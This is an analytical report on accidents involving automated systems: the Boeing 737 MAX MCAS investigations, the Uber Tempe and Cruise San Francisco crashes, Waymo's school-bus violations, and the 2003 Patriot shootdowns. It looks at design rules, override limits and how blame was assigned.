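The Ethiopian report of December 2022 attributed the second crash to MCAS and said little about the crew. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but objected that the draft it had seen treated the aircraft as unrecoverable. It said a crew that used the electric trim properly and reduced thrust could have recovered the aircraft. The French BEA, which had read out the flight recorders, had also asked the Ethiopians to analyse the crew's performance more fully, according to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*.

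The dispute was partly about procedure. Jennifer Homendy, Sumwalt's successor at the NTSB, called it "unprecedented" that Ethiopia had published the final report without letting the NTSB review it, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). The NTSB had commented on an earlier draft, but it objected that the text had since changed and that the published report left out its comments.

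The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off. It said Ethiopia's final report left out the evidence it had provided for this. The cause of the failure matters for maintenance and production, but much less for the design of MCAS, which should have tolerated the loss of a vane from any cause.

All three countries had interests in the outcome. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, and Boeing is one of the largest American manufacturers. France is home to Airbus, so the BEA had no obvious reason to protect Boeing, and its support makes the American criticism more credible. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played a greater part than the design.

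The flight data support the narrower American claim. The captain restored only part of the first MCAS movement, the engines stayed near take-off thrust, and the final electric trim inputs were too short. But the instructions Boeing and the FAA had issued after Lion Air were less helpful than the criticism implies. According to the NTSB, the FAA's directive told crews to set the trim switches to cutout and leave them there. A note added that pilots could first use electric trim to relieve the force on the column, but on this flight that step was necessary. A crew that remembered the main instruction and forgot the note would have ended up in roughly the same position as the crew of Ethiopian 302.

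### Did MCAS meet the standards?

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, said in April 2019 that Boeing had designed and certified MCAS according to its standards, and that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. The first claim is mostly correct about formal compliance. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance, and KNKT accepted that they had led to a design that met the certification requirements. But this is a weak defence, because it means the standards allowed a dangerous design.

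Without the angle-of-attack disagreement warning, the aircraft did not match the certified design. US rules require pilots to be able to understand alerts even when several appear together, and nobody had tested whether they could do so when the angle-of-attack reading was false. The international panel thought the documents were too fragmented for anyone to judge easily whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

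Computer scientists Bergstra and Burgess, working from public information, point out in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) that the MCAS software may have met its requirements exactly, in which case the fault lay in the requirements. If so, Lion Air 610 had all three kinds of failure that can affect an automated function: the vane sensor was a faulty component, the display software omitted the warning its specification required, and MCAS met an unsafe specification.

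The requirement was harder to get right than it looks in hindsight. Bergstra and Burgess argue that "use both sensors" has no clear meaning until designers decide which error they most want to prevent. If MCAS protected the aircraft from stalling, it should act when either vane showed a high angle, so that one failed vane could not disable it. If it only adjusted the feel of the controls, it should act only when both vanes did. Suppose each vane falsely reads high once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other. A system that acts on either reading will act wrongly about twice in 100,000 hours. A system that needs both will act wrongly about once in 10 billion hours, but it will fail to act when needed if either vane wrongly reads low.

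The two authors thought it very plausible that MCAS was not a stall-protection system. The international panel was less sure and asked the FAA to check how the aircraft stalled without MCAS. European regulators later flew the MAX with MCAS off and found the aircraft stable, which supports Boeing's eventual decision to let MCAS act only when both angle-of-attack vanes agree.

### Would better pilots have saved both aircraft?

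William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, made the best-known case for this view in The New York Times Magazine in September 2019. He accepted that Boeing's design was poor, but argued that pilots with good basic flying skills would have controlled the speed, trimmed the aircraft and switched off the electric trim.

A good deal of evidence supports his view. Lion Air 043 landed with the same fault, and in Boeing's simulator the aircraft remained controllable as long as pilots trimmed enough. According to KNKT, the crew of flight 610 left without discussing the faults recorded in the aircraft's log. They also never declared an emergency, so the controller gave them eight heading changes while they were struggling with the aircraft.

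Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009, disagreed. After trying the failure in a simulator, he told Congress that, even knowing what was coming, he could see how a crew might run out of time and altitude.

Boeing's records include 27 crew reports, from 2001 to 2018, of the stick shaker activating during or shortly after take-off on a 737. KNKT found that 18 of the flights returned, three diverted and five, including Lion Air 043, continued to their destinations. The outcome of the other flight is unknown. Crews of ordinary ability could evidently cope with a false stall warning, and most of these cases must have involved 737s without MCAS, since the MAX entered service only in 2017. Three crews faced the same warning together with repeated nose-down trim from MCAS, and two of them crashed.

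Lion Air 610 would probably have survived if its first officer had trimmed as much as the captain had, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 if its captain had trimmed fully before cutting power to the electric trim. But that doesn't make piloting the better thing to fix, because Boeing was going to sell thousands of these aircraft to airlines with very different training, and it could correct the design in all of them at once.

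### Five lessons for radiology

John Mongan and Marc Kohli, radiologists at the University of California, San Francisco, drew five lessons from the crashes for AI in medicine. HealthExec summarises their commentary:

- A safety system that malfunctions can create dangers that would not exist without it.
- Correct inputs matter as much as a correct algorithm, so developers should test the whole installed system and cross-check its data.
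- Users need to know that the system exists, what it does and how it may fail.
- A system that acts by itself should alert people clearly and have a "simple, fast and lasting" override.
- Regulation is necessary but may not be enough, especially if the regulator delegates its review.

The lesson about new dangers is well supported. Without MCAS, a pilot near a stall would have felt a lighter column than the rules allow, but with MCAS and a bad sensor, the pilot of a normally flying aircraft faced repeated dives. The point about users is right for Lion Air. HealthExec reports that both crews were "wholly unaware" of MCAS, but this is doubtful for the second crew because, according to the NTSB, Boeing had informed all MAX operators by then. That doesn't establish how much the Ethiopian pilots understood.

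No single control on the MAX gave pilots an adequate way to override MCAS. The trim switch stopped it for only five seconds, and the cutout switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim. No alert indicated that MCAS was active.

Mongan and Kohli acknowledge that most radiology AI only advises a doctor. A radiologist who distrusts its answer can ignore it and look at the scan again, but a pilot could not ignore a moving stabiliser. The lesson about override will therefore matter more if hospitals adopt systems that act on their own conclusions.

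### What AI papers get wrong about override

Several writers on AI oversimplify by describing the MAX crews as unable to override MCAS. Tallam (2025) writes in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* that MCAS could activate repeatedly "without human override". Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the pilots of both flights were "unable to override the system before impact". John McDermid, the safety engineer who wrote the University of York article, says that the Ethiopian pilots tried several times to override MCAS but could not.

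Lion Air 610's captain countered 21 MCAS commands in five minutes. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the trim motor, so one MCAS command had no effect, but they could not reverse the earlier trim by hand. Tallam says, more accurately, that manual override required excessive force once the stabiliser movements had accumulated.

In other automated systems too, a switch that stops the system may not undo what the system has already done. For example, an operator who halts a trading program still holds whatever it bought. Designers who conclude from the MAX only that it lacked an off switch may add one without solving the harder problem of how to recover after using it.

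Tallam also faults MCAS for not allowing for standard pilot response times. Boeing did allow for a response time, but its assumption was too optimistic. The paper also proposes corrective learning in real time, which the case does not support. Boeing's redesign works because it compares two sensors and limits what MCAS can do, and both are fixed rules. A controller that adjusted itself during the flight would have been learning from the same false reading.

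McDermid's own recommendation is more convincing. He argues that people can take over from an automated system only if they have the knowledge and time to do so, and that designers must provide both.

### Did Boeing drift into the accident?

"Normalisation of deviance" is sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organisation gradually accepts a practice that breaks its safety standards because nothing bad has happened yet. She developed it from the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which NASA launched the space shuttle in cold weather despite booster-seal damage on earlier flights. Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to the MAX and then to companies that develop advanced AI. They describe commercial pressure, false reassurance from past success, information that fails to reach the right people, and weak independent oversight.

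Commercial pressure and weak oversight at Boeing are well documented. The House report also supports the claim that FAA managers overruled their own engineers, but its MAX example concerned the protection of the rudder cables, not MCAS.

Reassurance from past success explains the expansion of MCAS less well. NASA engineers saw damaged seals come back from flight after flight, but Boeing expanded MCAS before any airline had flown it, so its engineers had no series of false activations to get used to. The explanation fits the assumption about pilots better, because Boeing used that assumption on all its models, and years of safe flying could easily have made it seem proven. It also fits the months between the two crashes. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the unmodified MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the aircraft keep flying with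 a new instruction to pilots while Boeing worked on the software.

Barkett and colleagues compare Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft with that of AI developers who write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. The comparison is reasonable, but Boeing had less freedom than a developer that writes its own standard, because Boeing's employees were checking the MAX against public rules written by a regulator that could ground the aircraft. They acknowledge that their evidence on AI companies is consistent with normalisation but doesn't prove it, since a company that revises its policies may simply be learning.

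They also recommend an independent investigator for AI modelled on the NTSB. The MAX record supports this, but it also shows that an independent investigation can include the manufacturer. Sumwalt told the Senate that technical advisers from Boeing and the FAA accompanied the NTSB's investigators to both crash sites. Investigators needed the advisers' knowledge of the aircraft, but Boeing did not control the conclusions.

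### Was MCAS a form of AI?

HealthExec calls MCAS "AI-incorporating". Tallam refers to "AI-driven control mechanisms" in a section on MCAS and Tesla's Autopilot, but also calls MCAS "a static rule-based system". Only the last description is correct, because MCAS compared a measured angle with a threshold and moved a motor. Tallam also suggests that MCAS showed "goal misgeneralization", in which a system applies a learned objective wrongly in new situations. The term doesn't apply to MCAS, which had not learned anything from data.

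The crashes reveal little about how learned systems go wrong internally. An engineer could read the MCAS rule and predict what it would do with a false angle-of-attack reading of 20 degrees, which is rarely possible with a large neural network. Boeing's problem was that nobody considered how pilots would handle that response while many alarms were going off.

In the University of York article, McDermid argues instead that MCAS was autonomous in effect, whatever Boeing had intended, because it made decisions without involving the pilots. On that view, the relevant questions are what the system can do without permission, which data it relies on, and what its designers expect of the person in charge. These questions apply whether a programmer wrote the rule or a computer learned it. The last is harder to answer for a learned system, because designers would have to test how people respond to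 behaviour that the designers themselves could not fully predict.

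## Self-driving cars: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

In the flight accidents so far, engineers had written all the logic by hand. Self-driving cars also depend on machine-learned perception software to recognise vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Other parts of the system, often fixed rules, decide how the car responds. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator who was supposed to supervise it was looking at her phone. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, with nobody on board, hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. In both crashes, the perception software was wrong about what was in front of or beneath the car, and the rules for responding made the outcome worse.

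### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own driving system, which combined cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. On the night of 18 March 2018, the SUV was driving itself along a lit road with a 45 mph limit. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, well away from any marked crossing. The system first detected her when she was about 350 feet away. This table follows its recorded data, as published in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

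| Seconds to impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the SUV's |
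| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency but did not brake hard. The SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

### How each new label erased her path

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. Suppose a person is 10 feet from the kerb, then 14 feet a second later and 18 feet a second after that. She is crossing at 4 feet per second, so the software can calculate when she will reach the car's lane. If it has only the last position, it cannot determine whether she is moving.

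Each time Uber's software reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It treated an unknown object as stationary. If an object kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software predicted that it would follow its lane. Neither prediction suited a woman walking across the road. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a marked crossing. It could predict such a path from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it classified her as a pedestrian continuously, and it never classified her as one.

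The changing labels were a perception error. The NTSB accepted that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. It refers to machine learning only in general terms and does not specify which components Uber had trained, but classifying objects is a typical task for a learned component. Discarding the earlier positions, however, was a design rule. Under that rule, the system would treat an object whose label kept changing as standing still or following its lane, wherever it was really going. This effect was predictable without knowing how the classifier worked.

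Uber could also have foreseen the need for the missing goal. It trained its operators to watch for people crossing between junctions, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### A one-second wait with no warning

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 0.71 g or increasing the braking faster than a set rate. When it detected an emergency, it did not brake for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second if the danger was real, but the system did not alert her when it began.

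Uber introduced this delay because it worried about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though not necessarily because of false alarms. The NTSB thought that a brief delay might be technically reasonable.

The rule for what the software did after one second is harder to defend. If maximum permitted braking could still prevent the collision, the software applied it. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even when braking hard would have made the collision less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

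Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 73 feet from the woman when the software registered the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking from that moment within the system's limits would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 mph. The faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash would have reduced it to about 22 mph, with less than a third of the energy of the actual impact. The delay and the cautious braking limits therefore both made the impact more severe, even after perception had failed for more than four seconds.

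The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one computer's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

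Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The SUV was also travelling near the highest speed at which the factory system was meant to protect pedestrians. But in independent closed-track tests at the crash speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the system also avoided the collision or greatly slowed the vehicle. Uber solved both compatibility problems after the crash, partly by changing its radar frequency, so it could probably have kept this protection from the start.

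### The operator and the empty seat beside her

The operator could take control at any time by braking, steering or accelerating, a much simpler override than the 737 MAX pilots had. But she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. In the three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman.

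The operator told investigators she had been using the system's tablet, but its data showed no activity. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The car's footage makes the road look much darker than investigators found it when they returned at the same time of night.

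Uber had made that inattention more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator so that it could run more cars. A second person could have spotted the pedestrian and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television.

Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy and dismissed nine. This operator had driven the same loop 73 times under automation, but the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked her recordings before the crash.

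### The NTSB's findings and a single defendant

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors. Automation complacency here means that people monitor a system less well when it rarely fails, as they do in experiments. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's crossing, probably while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

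Most of the NTSB's analysis, however, concerns Uber. The company's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no manager solely responsible for assessing the risks of road tests, and no formal safety plan. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, require developers to submit safety assessments, which were voluntary at the time. It also asked Arizona to review applications before allowing tests.

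After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It removed the one-second delay, kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and allowed the car to brake hard to lessen an impact. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. The new version also classified the woman correctly, so the result does not show how much the new rules would have helped if the software had still misclassified her.

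In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Was the operator a "moral crumple zone"?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish defines a moral crumple zone as a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human.

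Her main examples are Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there shut off cooling pumps that they should have left running, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water remained. Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse, but she objects to treating those actions separately from the decisions of the people who designed the controls and ran the plant.

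Not every accident creates a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to its operators that it had not delivered the dose. The operators could detect the fault only when patients reported pain. Months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the press covered the accidents. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, when people assign blame before investigators have worked out what happened.

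The response in the first days after the Tempe crash fit that pattern. Elish quotes the local police chief, who said that Uber would "likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the operator. At that point nobody outside Uber could have known about the discarded positions or the one-second delay.

The operator's control over the car fits less well. She had a simple and complete override, an unobstructed view and, according to the NTSB, enough time to react. She was also breaking a rule she knew. She deserves some blame, even if her employer could have done much more to prevent the lapse. But she had no control over the software's rules, the disabled Volvo brakes or the removal of her colleague, any of which might have changed the outcome.

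Elish wrote before the NTSB had finished its report, which strengthened the case against both the operator and Uber. Elish's concept fits the criminal outcome better than the investigation, because prosecutors charged only the operator, while the NTSB put the operator first but spent many pages on the company. The concept is useful here mainly because it directs attention to the people the courts never had to consider, and it doesn't require the operator to be innocent.

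### San Francisco: a pull-over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, with her pinned underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

In January 2024, Cruise and GM published an investigation they had commissioned. Koopman (2024), an analysis by an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes its two parts. The first is a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on who knew what and what they told others. The second is a redacted 86-page technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

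Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before they collided. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the error came after the robotaxi itself hit the pedestrian, when its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car was designed to respond to a side collision by pulling over to the outermost lane, but in this case it should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

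Pulling over after a light scrape is sensible, since a stationary car can block traffic or cause another crash, but it is extremely dangerous when someone may be under the car. The robotaxi had been tracking a nearby pedestrian moments before, so a rule could have required it to stay still until it had accounted for her. That rule would sometimes leave a car in the road unnecessarily, but this is usually a much smaller harm. The designers had to decide which error was worse, as with the lock on an airliner's reversers. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

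Nobody was on board the robotaxi to feel the impact and press a brake or a stop button. A remote operator would have had little time to look at the video, recognise what was happening and stop the car. At an average of 4 mph, for example, the robotaxi would have covered the 20 feet in about three and a half seconds. The Tempe car depended too heavily on a human supervisor, but without a supervisor, the robotaxi's software had to detect by itself when the car should not move.

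### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's staff and contractors took more than 100 photographs and videos at the scene that night. One contractor photographed a trail of blood on the street, according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024). Yet in early contacts with some regulators, Cruise said that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not mention that it had dragged her, Fortune (2024) reported.

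On 3 October, Cruise met regulators and city officials and played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging. Connection problems kept some of them from seeing all of it. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. According to IoT World Today, the firm criticised Cruise's leaders for being "fixated" on correcting reports that their car, rather than the Nissan, had caused the accident.

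On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because of this omission. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and, in December, laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Quinn Emanuel said that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. That conclusion deserves some caution. In a commentary, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but omitted GM's.

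In a settlement with federal prosecutors in November 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports on the crash. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

There was no operator on board to blame, and the consequences fell mainly on the company and its managers, as Elish's idea would lead us to expect. But Cruise also made its position much worse by the way it treated regulators, so we can't tell from this case how much the absence of a driver mattered. The technical error might have led to a recall and a temporary suspension even if Cruise had described it fully from the first day.

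### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

US drivers normally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after reports that its cars had passed such buses. In Austin, Texas, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

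Waymo finished a software update on 17 November and in December announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles that might pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. This suggests that the cars had often detected a reason to stop but then moved off when they should have waited. The cause could be an error of perception, such as losing track of the flashing lights, or an error in the rule for moving off.

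An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how the two can combine with a human mistake. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these preliminary NTSB findings.

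The question was reasonable, but a single wrong answer was enough to let the car proceed. Waymo could require a second check before a car passes a possible school bus, or allow the assistant to tell the car to keep waiting but not to proceed while a stop arm is visible. If a child had been hurt, the assistant could easily have become the moral crumple zone, although the company had chosen how much authority to give one answer from someone watching from another state.

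More caution can cause delays. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic when a power failure knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025. But a car that waits too long behind a school bus mostly causes delay, while one that moves too early may hit a child, so the rule for school buses should be stricter than a general rule for uncertain situations.

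Austin's school district had recorded 23 violations by late January and said they had continued after the recall, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo completed the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

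NHTSA's count is worrying, but it does not by itself show that the update had no effect. Suppose Waymo's cars committed 20 violations in the three months before an update, and half as many per month over the next nine. They would commit another 30, so 60% of the total would come after the update, even though it had halved the monthly rate. A fair comparison would also need the number of encounters with school buses, which probably changed as the service expanded. Some violations may also go uncited, since someone has to record and report each one.

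A change to learned perception needs testing on many buses, in different light and with different patterns of flashing lamps. Waymo met the Austin district in December 2025 to review how it collected data on such patterns. Incidents continued after the update, which suggests that Waymo's earlier tests had missed some situations its cars would meet.

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, into the robotaxi's path. According to Waymo, its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

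If those figures are right, the car's perception worked well and the automatic braking probably spared her a worse injury. But the comparison assumes that a human driver would also have been going 17 mph. With children, a crossing guard and stopped cars nearby, a careful driver might have been going more slowly.

Starting at 15 mph instead of 17 could have prevented the collision. At a constant rate of braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. The square of the robotaxi's speed in mph fell by at least 17² − 6², or 253. For a car that started at 15 mph, it would have had to fall by only 225 to reach zero, so with the same braking over the same distance, the car would have stopped before reaching her. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including their speed. The NTSB is also investigating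 the collision.

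## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries twice mistook friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died, and the second was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died. In both cases people were supervising the system and had the authority to prevent the engagement. A self-driving car that cannot identify an object can usually slow down or stop, but an air-defence crew that waits too long may die if the object is a missile.

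### How Patriot chooses a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computer uses flight paths and other characteristics to classify the objects that the radar tracks, for example as ballistic missiles or as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The battery also sends out a coded radio signal, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and the equipment on a friendly aircraft should reply automatically.

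*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes, both of which follow programmed rules. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded air, where objects are easier to mistake for one another. The Army's first guidance therefore told crews not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles.

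The AI Incident Database lists the F/A-18 shootdown as Incident 445 and attributes it to an "AI system deployed by US Navy". The Army, not the Navy, operated the batteries, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Patriot had learned its rules from data.

### The Tornado: one minute and no reply

The main British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew of a nearby battery were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

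Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operators' training.

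The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have prevented the engagement. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler one, Mode 1. The battery had working Mode 4 equipment but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF had passed a ground check before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal in flight. The board thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. It counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but their absence may not have mattered, because the Tornado's IFF could not have replied in either mode without power.

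A correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Patriot's criteria for identifying hostile missiles included the lack of a reply. This was reasonable because missiles don't carry IFF, but it also made a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF more likely to be classified as a missile.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had a wider picture of the airspace. The poor connection may also have made it harder for them to get the Mode 1 codes.

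If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which might have saved their lives against a real missile.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF. It found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves as a contributory factor, along with the classification criteria, training and air route planning. The British list is more useful for prevention, because another aircraft's IFF was bound to fail eventually.

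### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

Hawley writes that after the Tornado was shot down, some units put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted to check each engagement before firing.

On 2 April, two batteries near Karbala reported an incoming missile to their command centre. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report made the operators at all three sites more confident. The summary did not explain the error, which Hawley attributes to radar interference that produced a track of a nonexistent ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* adds that such "ghost tracks" could appear when neighbouring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second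 report was poor confirmation of the first, because both came from the same interference.

The tactical director at the command centre then ordered the launchers to ready, according to Hawley only as preparation. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the supposed missile and found the F/A-18.

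As at Nagoya, the person in charge had lost track of the mode that determined what an action would do. The standby arrangement was supposed to give people more control, but under it they could not prepare a launcher without also letting it fire.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the pilot's father said the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. If so, the director had very little time to realise that a launcher had fired when he had not intended it to, and that its target was not a missile. NBC News also quotes Central Command's finding that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action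 was warranted.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a short summary of its task force's classified report on Patriot. The task force also considered a third incident, in which the pilot of a US F-16 fired at a Patriot battery that he took for an enemy one. It identified three shortfalls:

- Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown this before the war, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.
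- Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not share and combine their data nearly as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic operation, and its crews' training to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not this war.

The numbers of flights and missiles help explain the third shortfall. In 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while US Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. The two shootdowns amount to only one for every 20,500 flights, but they made up 18% of the eleven engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2% of engagements.

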